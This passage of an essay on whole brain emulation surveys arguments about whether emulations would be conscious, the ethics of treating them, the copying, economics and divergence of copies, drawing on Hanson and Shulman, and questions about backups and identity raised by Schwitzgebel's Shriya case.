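Even if every step works, the woman ends up with a separate chip in place of each neuron. An emulation on 20,000 GPUs is arranged differently, since each GPU calculates the states of millions of neurons. Chalmers therefore extends the series by merging the replacements until a single device tracks every neuron's state in its memory. He argues that the pattern of cause and effect survives, because the stored states still affect one another as the neurons did.

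### Objections to conscious computers

John Searle's best-known reply is that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to feel anything. In *Can computers think*, he argues against the view that anything running the right program has a mind, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. Searle holds that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that a program can only describe the process.

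Functionalists reply that simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator really does add, and an emulation with a loudspeaker could hold a conversation. Searle's comparison works only if consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic, which is the point in dispute.

Searle also considered brain emulation specifically in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but the man doesn't understand them, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Functionalists accept that they do. This sounds absurd, but so would the claim that three pounds of cells can understand Chinese if we didn't already know that they can.

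Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more technical reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. It measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system's parts, acting as a whole, constrain its past and future states beyond what they would do separately. Φ depends on the physical hardware, not the program. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Φ stays very low whatever program is running. A chip with physical neurons and feedback connections could have a much higher Φ while running the same brain model.

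No one can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, so this conclusion about computers relies on the theory's starting assumptions and small worked examples. Some large grids of simple logic gates also have high Φ, though they do nothing intelligent. Critics consider this a refutation, but Tononi accepts that such grids would be conscious. His supporters must also accept that someone who was moved from neuron-like chips to an ordinary processor could lose all experience while continuing to describe it in detail.

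The neuroscientist Anil Seth, another sceptic, argues that consciousness is rooted in the way a living body regulates itself to stay alive, and that emotions reflect how well this is going. A computer does not have to keep itself alive in this way. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, suggests that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might need far more detail than its supporters expect.

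Builders could give an emulation a virtual body, with a virtual heartbeat and metabolism. Functionalists would say that this supplies whatever is missing, but Searle would say that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. Every creature generally agreed to be conscious has both a brain and a living body, so observation can't yet show which of the two matters for consciousness.

Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulated person's answers to questions about consciousness and pain would be "philosophically relevant information". But a faithful copy would give the same answers as the original person whether or not it was conscious. If it complained that all the colours had gone, this would mainly show that the copy was inaccurate.

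### What experts think

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collected the views of six MIT researchers, which differed widely. Ila Fiete thought that transferring consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepted that a detailed simulation might be conscious in principle, but said that no theory was good enough to justify trusting any measurement of consciousness in it.

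*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Its 67 respondents had relevant expertise. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a survey in which Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers questioned people recruited through two consciousness conferences. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of AI researchers and the American public.

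| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 67 experts (Caviola and Saad) | Could a brain simulation have experiences, in principle? | median 88% |
| the same | Could a machine-learning system? | median 70% |
| the same | Will digital minds exist by 2030? By 2050? | medians 20% and 50% |
| 247 people from consciousness conferences | Are some current AI systems conscious? Some future ones? | 6% and 39% chose each |
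| 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults | Will AI have subjective experience by 2034? | medians 25–30% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The conference survey may have the opposite bias, because it had no "don't know" option and unsure people may have left the AI boxes unticked. Its questions were also about AI in general, not emulations.

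Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience, yet expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. This comparison is more informative than any single figure. One participant realised midway that, in light of emulation, they should have given a higher answer to an earlier question about whether digital minds are possible at all. The 88 per cent figure applies to the best possible brain simulation, not to an early one with faulty chemistry.

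Philosophers are more divided than that figure might suggest. Functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind in a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, but only 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether AI systems could soon be conscious.

### Sandberg's rule

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone answers that question. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy, under which researchers should start by assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and look after it accordingly. They would give an emulated mouse or person the care owed to a biological one, without claiming that emulations feel anything.

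*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Emma, an imaginary emulated woman. She shows many proposed markers of consciousness, so she deserves serious moral consideration even though consciousness might require biology. The markers are weak evidence, because a good copy of a person would show most of them whether or not it was conscious. The stakes are a better reason for caution, since a one in ten chance that Emma can feel pain would make hurting her for convenience a serious risk.

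Caution can also do harm, because emulated animals might replace live ones in experiments. If an emulated mouse has a probability p of suffering as a live mouse would, and a laboratory runs n emulated trials in place of each live one, expected suffering falls only if n × p is less than 1. Replacing trials one for one can't increase it. But a laboratory that ran 100 emulated trials for each live one would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the emulations did not suffer to expect a reduction.

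Sandberg expected the first attempts to involve animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. The rule requires little for Eon's virtual fly, because scientists don't know whether real flies have feelings and the model is far from a full emulation. Andregg said that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and wants to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". But the model can't form long-term memories, so those surroundings could have no lasting effect on it. Avoiding simulated injuries would be a more useful precaution and would take almost no effort.

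The case for protecting an emulated mouse is stronger, because there is good evidence that mice feel pain. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. That would suit many experiments on memory but not studies of pain, where researchers would have to justify the pain as they would with live mice. Chomanski points out that the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice used in research, so American law is a poor guide to how much justification is enough.

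### Test runs and faulty emulations

If emulations can suffer, much of that suffering might happen before any of them works properly. Builders would probably run early versions thousands of times to find errors, including seizures and false signals of injury from the virtual body. An emulated mouse with a broken motor system could be in distress but unable to squeak or run away. Builders would therefore need to monitor the neurons involved in pain as well as the animal's behaviour, and stop a run if those neurons stayed active for no good reason.

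In a passage reproduced by Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities. The machines would experience their own defects, he says, and would have no representative on any ethics committee. Metzinger wants a ban on research into artificial consciousness, according to Chomanski, while John Basl favours milder safeguards. A ban would prevent this suffering, but it would also rule out emulations that might live well.

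Sandberg's rule is hardest to apply to a partial or faulty human emulation, because such an emulation differs from the original brain. Few people would expect a model of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex to feel anything, but people don't agree on how much more of the brain a model would need before it might feel something. A cautious team could add the circuits for pain and distress last.

A complete emulation with faulty simulated brain chemistry might feel less than the original person did, or it might feel constant panic. A patient with a similar brain disorder would then be a better guide to how to treat it than the healthy original.

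Sandberg likewise argues that it is wrong to turn off an emulation if it would be wrong to turn off life support for a human in the same condition. In the passage that BioEdge quotes, he warns that this could leave researchers responsible for many emulated "patients" who need a great deal of care and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $40,000 an hour, each emulation would cost about $350 million a year.

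A laboratory could pause a damaged emulation without harming it further, which a hospital cannot do with a human patient. Pausing would end any distress immediately and leave open the chance of repair. However, it would also suit the people paying to run the emulation, who would have little reason to restart it.

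## Making and running copies

An operator who can pause an emulation can also copy it. The software stops every processor at the same step, and each one writes its share of the state to a shared file. If some processors stopped later than others, the file could contain spikes that had reached one cell before another had sent them. The saved state includes the connections and their strengths, the voltage of every neuron, the chemical levels, any spikes in transit between cells, the state of the virtual body, and the model's place in its sequence of random numbers. The operator sends the file to a second cluster of computers, which loads it and calculates the next step.

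The original can resume as soon as the processors have saved the snapshot, but sending the file takes longer. For an emulation with 4 petabytes of state and a link that carries one terabit a second:

(4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹² bits a second = 32,000 seconds, or about 8.9 hours

If the original ran at five times human speed in the meantime, it would live through nearly two more days before the copy started. Copying a running emulation would still be far easier than starting again from the scan. The raw images, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate at a zettabyte or more, would take over 250 years to send on the same link.

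Sending the file to 100 clusters one after another would take 37 days. If every cluster that had the file passed it on, the number of copies would double every nine hours, and all 100 clusters would have the file in under three days.

A pruned emulation needs about 20,000 GPUs and would cost $40,000 an hour to run, so 100 copies would cost $4 million an hour. Without pruning, 100 copies of a 4-petabyte emulation would cost $10 million an hour. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* projected that the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 40 million such GPUs by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 2,000 pruned emulations if they did nothing else.

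### Saving only the connections

An operator might try to shrink the file by saving only the wiring and the strength of each synapse. Most of the saving would come from leaving out the variables that plasticity needs at each synapse, which make up nearly half of an uncompressed file. These include calcium levels, traces of recent spikes, and markers for changes that have begun but aren't yet permanent. Leaving out the voltages would hardly help, because even with five compartments per neuron and four numbers for each, they would take up about 7 terabytes, less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

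A copy started from such a file would have lost its train of thought, and probably some memories of the previous few hours, because those were still settling into the synapses. It should otherwise remember its life, much as people do after a coma or deep cooling.

Restarting an emulation without its complete saved state might be harder than restarting a patient's brain activity. A patient's neurons begin firing again by themselves, but the operator of an emulation would have to choose a starting voltage for every neuron. Nobody knows which voltages would lead to ordinary waking activity and which to something like a seizure. Saving the complete state, including the voltages, avoids this problem.

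### How fast copies diverge

Two copies stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs at the same steps, use the same random numbers, and get the same results from their arithmetic. When thousands of processors add up numbers, the order of addition can vary from run to run, so the rounded totals may differ in the last digit.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly small differences grow in a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state at 40 moments and resumed it twice from each, using different random numbers for the noise in its synapses and ion channels. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as between unrelated runs. The last detectable similarity disappeared after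 about 400 milliseconds.

The team then gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs diverged more slowly than before but ended up about as far apart. Even a tiny current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. A rounding error would presumably do the same, so keeping copies identical would require software that repeats every calculation exactly.

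However, two copies can have completely different voltages and still be much the same person. In the same model, weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and made neurons fire at nearly the same times in every run. Two copies listening to the same sentence would probably hear the same words. Their opinions and habits depend largely on synapses, which change more slowly than voltages do. Nobody knows how long two copies in identical rooms would take to form different opinions.

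An employer would usually want copies to diverge, because identical ones would produce the same work. Identical copies would be useful mainly for checking hardware, since a difference in their outputs would mean one machine had made an error.

### Permanent copies and copies for an hour

Anyone who makes a copy has to decide how long it will run. In the scenario from Cold Takes, a permanent copy has its own rights, owes nothing to the person who made it, and starts with the same long contract to keep it running that any other new digital person gets. The scenario also allows temporary copies, which run fast until they finish a job and then run slowly in retirement.

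Letting emulations retire at a slow speed seems cheap. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has $10 in savings. Invested at 1 per cent, the savings would earn 10 cents a year, enough to run the em at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely.

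On present estimates, slowing an emulation down would save money only up to a point. Its GPUs mainly hold its synapses, so it needs the same number at any speed. An operator could instead keep the snapshot on disk and load it for short sessions. A retired em averaging a thousandth of human speed would experience just under nine hours a year, and the computing would cost about $70,000. Storing the file would cost about $1 million a year, so slowing the em further would save very little.

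Hanson expects most ems to be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. An em would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire once the work was done. Many spur tasks would last about a subjective hour, partly because people tire. According to figures Slate Star Codex quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by 1 per cent a minute during rest.

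Breaks would therefore take up only about a tenth of the working day, but Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of that saving probably comes from skipping sleep and leisure. A worker who works 8 to 12 hours a day has to run for 24, whereas a spur could work for its whole life.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes repeatedly restarting an emulated worker from a rested state. The operator saves the emulation's state regularly, picks the saved state in which it was most productive, and starts a fresh copy from it for each short task. If a task needs background reading, the operator takes a new snapshot after the reading and starts the copies from that. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Slate Star Codex describes a version in which one emulation goes on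 holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, all of which remember a life of almost constant holidays, then works them for 24 hours and deletes them.

What a spur learns is normally lost when it ends. If a surgeon's spur discovers a better way to close a wound, the next spur won't know it unless the first leaves a note or someone finds a way to recombine their memories. Spurs therefore suit jobs in which little carries over from one day to the next. They would also need a snapshot stored beside the processors, since a nine-hour transfer would be too slow for an hour's work.

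A spur's forgetting is useful for some jobs. Hanson imagines two ems who don't trust each other putting copies of themselves into a sealed computer that can send out only a single yes or no. One copy shows the other its secret evidence, the second reports whether it is convinced, and both end without revealing anything else.

An employer who wants a specialist could train one em for years and then copy it, which spreads the cost of the training over all the copies. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, so that colleagues start work already knowing one another. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects most copying to happen when an em is most productive, at a subjective age of around 50.

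### Clans and superorganisms

Hanson calls all the copies descended from one human a clan. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than identical twins do. They might raise money, negotiate pay and accept legal liability as a group. Members would still have their own interests, and Hanson expects clans to discourage them from arguing or competing with one another.

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Because members accept deletion, the group could restart its workers from states saved at their best moments. It could also test teaching methods on copies and keep only the copies that learn most. To get trustworthy officials, it could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively, copy it, and replace each copy before experience changes its values.

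A superorganism would also profit more easily from its improvements. An ordinary enhanced em might copy itself until its wages collapsed, or someone might pirate it. A superorganism could limit its own numbers and keep its price high without relying on patent law.

Some people would need little persuading to join. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is what matters might regard deletion, followed by replacement with last night's copy, as no worse than forgetting an evening. Someone else might regard it as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers do. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that people would be willing to be deleted, because the person in the survey question has a successor with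 all their memories, while nobody remembers a deleted spur's last hour.

Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let them outbid emulations that refuse deletion, and they could become a majority in an unregulated market. They could also accept heavy losses in war, because an attacker that lost 90 per cent of its members to retaliation could replace them once it had built new hardware.

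Hanson raised several objections in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks starting every copy from a single version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learned. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that values can be kept in one small part of a mind while the rest adapts, so checking for divergence and correcting it could be expensive.

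Hanson's main objection is that most of the gains don't require shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade already let strangers co-operate. An em could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its running costs. Superorganisms would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and could apply it to their own members at little extra cost. If sharing values proves worthwhile, Hanson expects groups somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

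Hanson and Shulman agree on more than this suggests, since Hanson's forecast also includes many spurs that accept their end. They mainly disagree about whether a copy needs loyalty or only a contract. A contract is probably enough for a spur that lives for an hour, because it has little time to change its mind. A contract looks weaker for a copy that runs for six months and makes friends, and someone would have to enforce it. Shulman's solution is to delete copies before they reach that point, but this loses the experience that Hanson wants to keep.

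### Why wages might fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose an emulated worker earns w dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. While w is greater than c, someone can profit by starting another copy. Each new copy competes for the same work and pushes w down, so copying stops only when w has fallen to c. Human wages can stay far above the cost of food and rent partly because producing another worker takes two or three decades.

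Hanson has made this argument since 1994. In the book he predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities by the time employers can choose from the scans of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful adjustments to them. He also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, because there would be so many workers. The argument assumes that anyone may make copies, so legal limits on copying could keep wages from falling that far.

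At present prices, the argument gives no reason to make even one copy. Emulated work would cost $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, against about $200 for a senior professional, so c is 40 to 200 times as high as w. Those figures assume the emulation works every hour it runs. If it spent half its time asleep or relaxing, each hour of work would cost twice as much. Without that extra cost, an emulation would become as cheap as the professional in 11 to 15 years if the price of computing halved every two years.

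Copying could become profitable sooner for a few people. An executive who earns $20 million for 2,500 hours of work makes $8,000 an hour, which is the bottom of the range. But few jobs pay that much, and copies of the executive would compete for them.

Hanson also assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human work. He stated this premise on a mailing list (Hanson 2000), and Robert Bradbury replied that hardware would take a while to become cheap enough. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supposes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems appear.

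That now looks unlikely. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might come by the late 2040s, but thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten.

Programming is the clearest example of the problem. Slate Star Codex explained the em economy with a company that fills a thousand programming jobs by copying one programmer, but AI agents are already taking over that kind of work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that useful agents were a decade away. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

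In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 per cent overall.

If this assumption is wrong, the reasoning about wages would still hold, but it would apply to AI instead. Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models intelligent machines in general. In that model, computers at first raise human wages by making people's remaining work more valuable, but later they can lower wages by taking over jobs. If AI could do a job, companies would run more copies of it until the price of the work fell to the cost of running the AI. To cover its costs, an emulation would have to do as much work as the thousand or more AI copies that its GPUs could run instead. It would then find paid work mainly where a customer wanted a particular person.

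### Whom employers would copy

If emulations became cheap enough to employ, small differences between people could have very large effects. Suppose that one programmer's copies do 2 per cent less work than another's on the same hardware. Employers would copy the better programmer until the price of the work fell to the cost of running those copies. If running a copy costs $40,000 an hour, each copy of the other programmer would lose $800 an hour, so nobody would run any. Today the second-best programmer still finds a job because an employer can hire the best one only once.

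Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems would descend from a few hundred humans, and that he was already too old to have a chance of being one. In the book he compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be unusually conscientious, agreeable, religious and fond of early mornings.

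Willingness to be copied could matter more than skill. If spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, someone who refused to make them would have to be two or three times as productive to compete with someone who agreed. Few professionals are that much better than their closest rivals. Slate Star Codex points out that even if most people found the arrangement horrifying, the few who didn't could fill all the jobs. In his 1994 essay, Hanson called this a return of Darwinian evolution to human values, and expected most uploads to end up valuing life even when it was hard or short.

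In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan imagined an employer making a few dozen copies of a worker and threatening to kill them to find out how much they could achieve. The employer would then demand as much from every other copy, under threat of torture. Caplan expected employers to select for obedience, and he saw little risk of a revolt because they could choose docile people to scan.

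Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit. A slave needs the same hardware as a free em, so an owner would save very little by not paying wages. This answers only part of Caplan's case, because he expects threats to make ems work harder. At present prices, 10 per cent more work from the same hardware would be worth $4,000 an hour. In a market where a 2 per cent difference decides who gets copied, employers would be under pressure to try threats. But fear might make ems worse at skilled work, and competition would then favour kinder employers.

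Hanson doesn't think employers would select only obedient drudges to copy. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, worried that ems would have little in their lives besides work. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander had a full-time job and still wrote long analyses in his spare time, and that employers would want to copy someone like that much as he was.

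That may be true of the first scan, but selection would continue afterwards. Employers could compare different snapshots of Alexander and keep copying whichever did the most work. Spurs leave no copies of their own, so the chosen snapshot might be one saved on an unusually good morning, and all later versions would descend from it.

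## Backing up and restoring a mind

If a fire destroys the computers running an emulation, the operator can load a stored snapshot, or backup, on other machines. The emulation will wake up remembering its life before the snapshot and nothing after it.

The age of the backup determines how much the emulation loses. If an operator makes a backup once a year and the computers fail at a random moment, the average loss is six months, or two and a half years of subjective time for an emulation running at five times human speed. The US standards agency NIST advises organisations to decide in advance how old a backup they could accept, a limit it calls the recovery point objective.

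### Full and incremental backups

A full backup saves every variable in the emulation. An incremental backup saves only the variables that have changed since the previous backup. For an emulation with 4 petabytes of state, a year of daily backups would take up:

Full: 365 × 4 PB = 1,460 PB, or about 1.5 exabytes

Incremental, if 1 per cent of the state changes each day: 4 PB + (364 × 0.04 PB) ≈ 19 PB

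An increment would also take only about five minutes to send over a one-terabit link, against 8.9 hours for the full state.

To restore the emulation from increments, the operator loads the full backup and then applies every later change in order. If one increment is unreadable, the operator can restore only the days before it. If each file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, a chain of 365 files has a 3.6 per cent chance of containing at least one bad file. Making a new full backup every month would shorten the chain. The costs below use the same storage price as before, $1 million a year for 4 petabytes.

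| Daily schedule | Data after a year | Yearly cost of storing it | Files needed to restore the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backups | 1,460 PB | $365 million | 1 |
| One full backup, then increments | 19 PB | $5 million | 365 |
| Monthly full backups, with increments between | 62 PB | $16 million | up to 31 |

The assumed 1 per cent rate may be far too low. Almost every synapse receives thousands of spikes a day, and each spike slightly alters the plasticity variables that make up nearly half of the file. If half the state changed each day, a year of increments would fill about 730 petabytes. To get down to 1 per cent, the software would have to ignore changes too small to matter, and nobody knows how small a change must be to ignore it safely.

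Hanson expects that ems can afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At five times human speed, that is one a minute. Sending 4 petabytes to another site in a minute would take more than 500 one-terabit links. Saving the state on site is more realistic, since each of 50,000 GPUs could write its 80 gigabytes to a fast drive beside it in about a minute. The operator would have to keep overwriting these local backups to save space, and a fire could destroy them along with the emulation. A sensible operator would therefore make frequent backups on site and less frequent ones far away.

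### Storing and checking backups

For important files, NIST recommends keeping three copies on two types of storage, with one copy off-site. In 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' work files. The government judged the files hard to recover because they had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"*. An unnamed source quoted by Tom's Hardware blamed the lack of a backup on the size of the store, which was about a fifth that of a 4-petabyte emulation.

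Files can also decay, or an intruder can alter them. To detect this, an operator calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and stores it separately. Before restoring the file, the operator calculates the hash again and compares the two. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026), written for the computers that control factories and power stations, recommends hashes and storage media that nobody can overwrite. However, a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the operator saved it. If a faulty learning rule had been harming the emulation for months, every recent backup would contain the damage and still pass this check. Operators therefore need to keep some old backups as well as the latest.

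An intact file may still fail to run, so the guide also recommends regularly restoring backups on spare systems. Testing an emulation's backup this way starts a new copy. If emulations have minds, that copy is a second person who remembers the same life and may not want to be stopped when the test ends.

A very short run would avoid most of this problem. The tester could give the restored copy the same inputs and random numbers that the original received just after the snapshot, run it for ten milliseconds, and check that every value matches. That is probably too short for a thought, but it is also too short for most synapses to receive a spike. The tester would have to rely on the hash to check those synapses, and the run would not show whether the copy could still learn. For a longer test, the operator could pause the original and let the restored copy continue its life. Only one of them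 would be running at any time, but if a fault appeared after a month, going back to the original would erase that month's experiences.

Restoration also needs somewhere to run the emulation. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* distinguishes cold sites, which have space and power but no computers, from hot sites, which have everything ready. A hot site for a 4-petabyte emulation would need about 50,000 idle GPUs, which would cost $100,000 an hour, as much as running a second copy. Most emulations would have to use a cold site and wait for hardware. The guide warns that a shared commercial site may not have room for all its customers after a large disaster. The emulation would not experience the wait, but its friends' lives could have changed by the time it woke.

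### The case of Shriya

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines two conscious AI persons with robot bodies, Shriya and her partner Alaleh. He stipulates that they think and feel much as humans do, so the case applies equally to emulated minds. Each has an expensive backup made once a year.

Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later Shriya-2 arrives in a new body, restored from a five-month-old backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Alaleh tells her what happened in between, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her to a video game character sent back to a save point, and suggests this may be why Shriya was willing to jump. Shriya-2 would presumably be just as willing, because she doesn't remember the accident.

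He asks whether Alaleh should mourn, and whether losing the missing months is more like death or amnesia. If Shriya hadn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, Alaleh would get back a partner aged 25 instead of 35. If the last backup dated from when Shriya was five, Alaleh would get a child who would probably grow into a very different person.

Shriya-2 keeps Shriya's possessions, but her obligations are less clear. In July, Shriya promised to give lectures in China, and Shriya-2 dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. But the age of the backup makes no difference to the organisers, who have booked the hall either way. Since Shriya-2 has kept Shriya's money, it seems fair for her to at least repay any fee and cover their losses.

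Schwitzgebel also asks whether she should accept a Nobel prize for work that Shriya did after the backup. She could reasonably collect it on Shriya's behalf, as a widow might, but claiming the credit for those months would make it harder to disclaim the blame for them.

### Crimes the restored person can't remember

Suppose Shriya also committed a crime in July. Shriya-2 could argue that a duplicate made by putting the March backup into a second body immediately would not be guilty of what Shriya did four months later. Her own case differs only in that the backup was installed later, and a delay can't make an innocent person guilty.

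This is a strong argument about blame. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that we already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and they suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility too. But Shriya-2 developed from the Shriya who existed in March, not from the one who committed the crime. Conscious Entities (2015) describes a different case, in which engineers move a robot's mind to a new body after its crime and the robot confesses. The robot still seems guilty in its new body, because the saved state includes the decision to commit the crime.

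A reader commenting on *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* objected that if restoration cancelled guilt, people could commit crimes and then restore themselves. A punishment deters someone only if the harm to them, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what they expect to gain. Someone who made a backup the night before a robbery and didn't mind being restored would risk losing only a day. The reader concluded that Shriya-2, the restored copy, must be punishable. Several copies could divide the punishment, as long as the total was still enough to deter an offender who cared about all of them.

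The objection shows that the law can't let offenders escape all consequences by being restored, but that doesn't mean Shriya-2 should go to prison. A robber who plans to be restored wants the restored version to have the money, so confiscating it would remove much of the motive. If the robber made the plan before the backup, the restored version would remember making it and could be guilty of conspiracy. Hanson expects courts to use archived copies as evidence of what someone knew and intended. Confiscation wouldn't deter revenge, though, and a careful offender could leave the planning until after the backup. Even punishing Shriya-2 wouldn't deter someone who didn't care what happened to her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when members of a group are willing to sacrifice themselves, the law may have to penalise the group or its creators instead.

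Philosophers disagree about whether a duplicate must be the same person as the offender to be punished for the crime. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Mark Walker argues that criminal punishment gives us moral reasons to accept that one person can branch into several. *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023) rejects his theory and draws on agency law, under which one person can be liable for another's acts. Agency law fits compensation better than prison, since employers often pay for an employee's negligence but are rarely jailed for it.

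### Suicide, murder and rescue

Schwitzgebel next supposes that Shriya-2 falls into an unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a Shriya-3 restored from before the depression will be happier. He asks whether this is suicide. It resembles a drastic treatment that erases some of the patient's memories, but depression distorts judgement, and whatever caused it might affect Shriya-3 too. A safer option would be to pause Shriya-2 and keep her current state while running the earlier one, so that she could return if someone found a cure.

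If someone else kills Shriya-2, the crime might seem less serious when her backup is ten days old than when it is ten years old. But the killer also risks the backup failing. If one restoration in 20 fails, killing someone with an up-to-date backup still carries a 5 per cent chance of ending their life permanently. Schwitzgebel raises a similar case, in which a villain secretly deletes a backup that its owner turns out not to need. The deletion seems closest to reckless endangerment, and it would be worse if the owner went parachuting believing the backup still existed.

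Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only their memories since the last backup. He left open whether an emulation could ethically volunteer for a painful, lethal experiment on condition that it was then restored. Restoring it would delete its memory of the experiment but wouldn't undo the pain.

In Schwitzgebel's last emergency, firefighters can save either a human couple or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but worries that always putting irreplaceable people first would deny AI persons fully equal rights, especially if the same rule governed health care. A rule based on what each person would lose is easier to defend. It would favour an AI person without a backup over a human with one, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status is compatible with giving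 a scarce treatment to the patient who would benefit more. But the rule would give people a reason to hide their backups or not make any. Schwitzgebel asks whether the public should pay for secure storage for those who can't afford it, and such a rule strengthens the case for doing so.

### Whether death comes in degrees

Schwitzgebel concludes that death may be a matter of degree. In *New in Draft*, a post about his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), he describes a "Death Dilemma" in which either we keep a sharp line between living and dying, and some deaths lose much of their moral importance, or we preserve that importance by accepting that some events are only partly deaths. He suggests that a death might be more deathlike the more the replacement differs from the person who died, whether because the backup was old or inaccurate.

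Shriya at 35 differs from Shriya at five by the same amount whether she grew up normally or an accident sent her back to her childhood backup, but only the accident destroys anything. Difference alone therefore can't be the right measure of the loss. It would be better to measure what nobody carries on, such as her memories, friendships and plans. Schwitzgebel raises a related doubt by imagining two duplicates who separated 20 years ago and have led almost identical lives. They barely differ, but the death of one might still be much like an ordinary death, because her spouse loved her in particular.

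These examples support degrees of loss more clearly than degrees of death. One could say that Shriya died completely but that her death was less bad than most, just as many people think it less tragic to die at 95 than at 20. Whether Shriya, as she falls, should expect to wake up in a new body depends on which theory of identity is true. Nautilus questions the common assumption that backups could make an AI immortal, because a program isn't a concrete thing.

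### How backups go wrong

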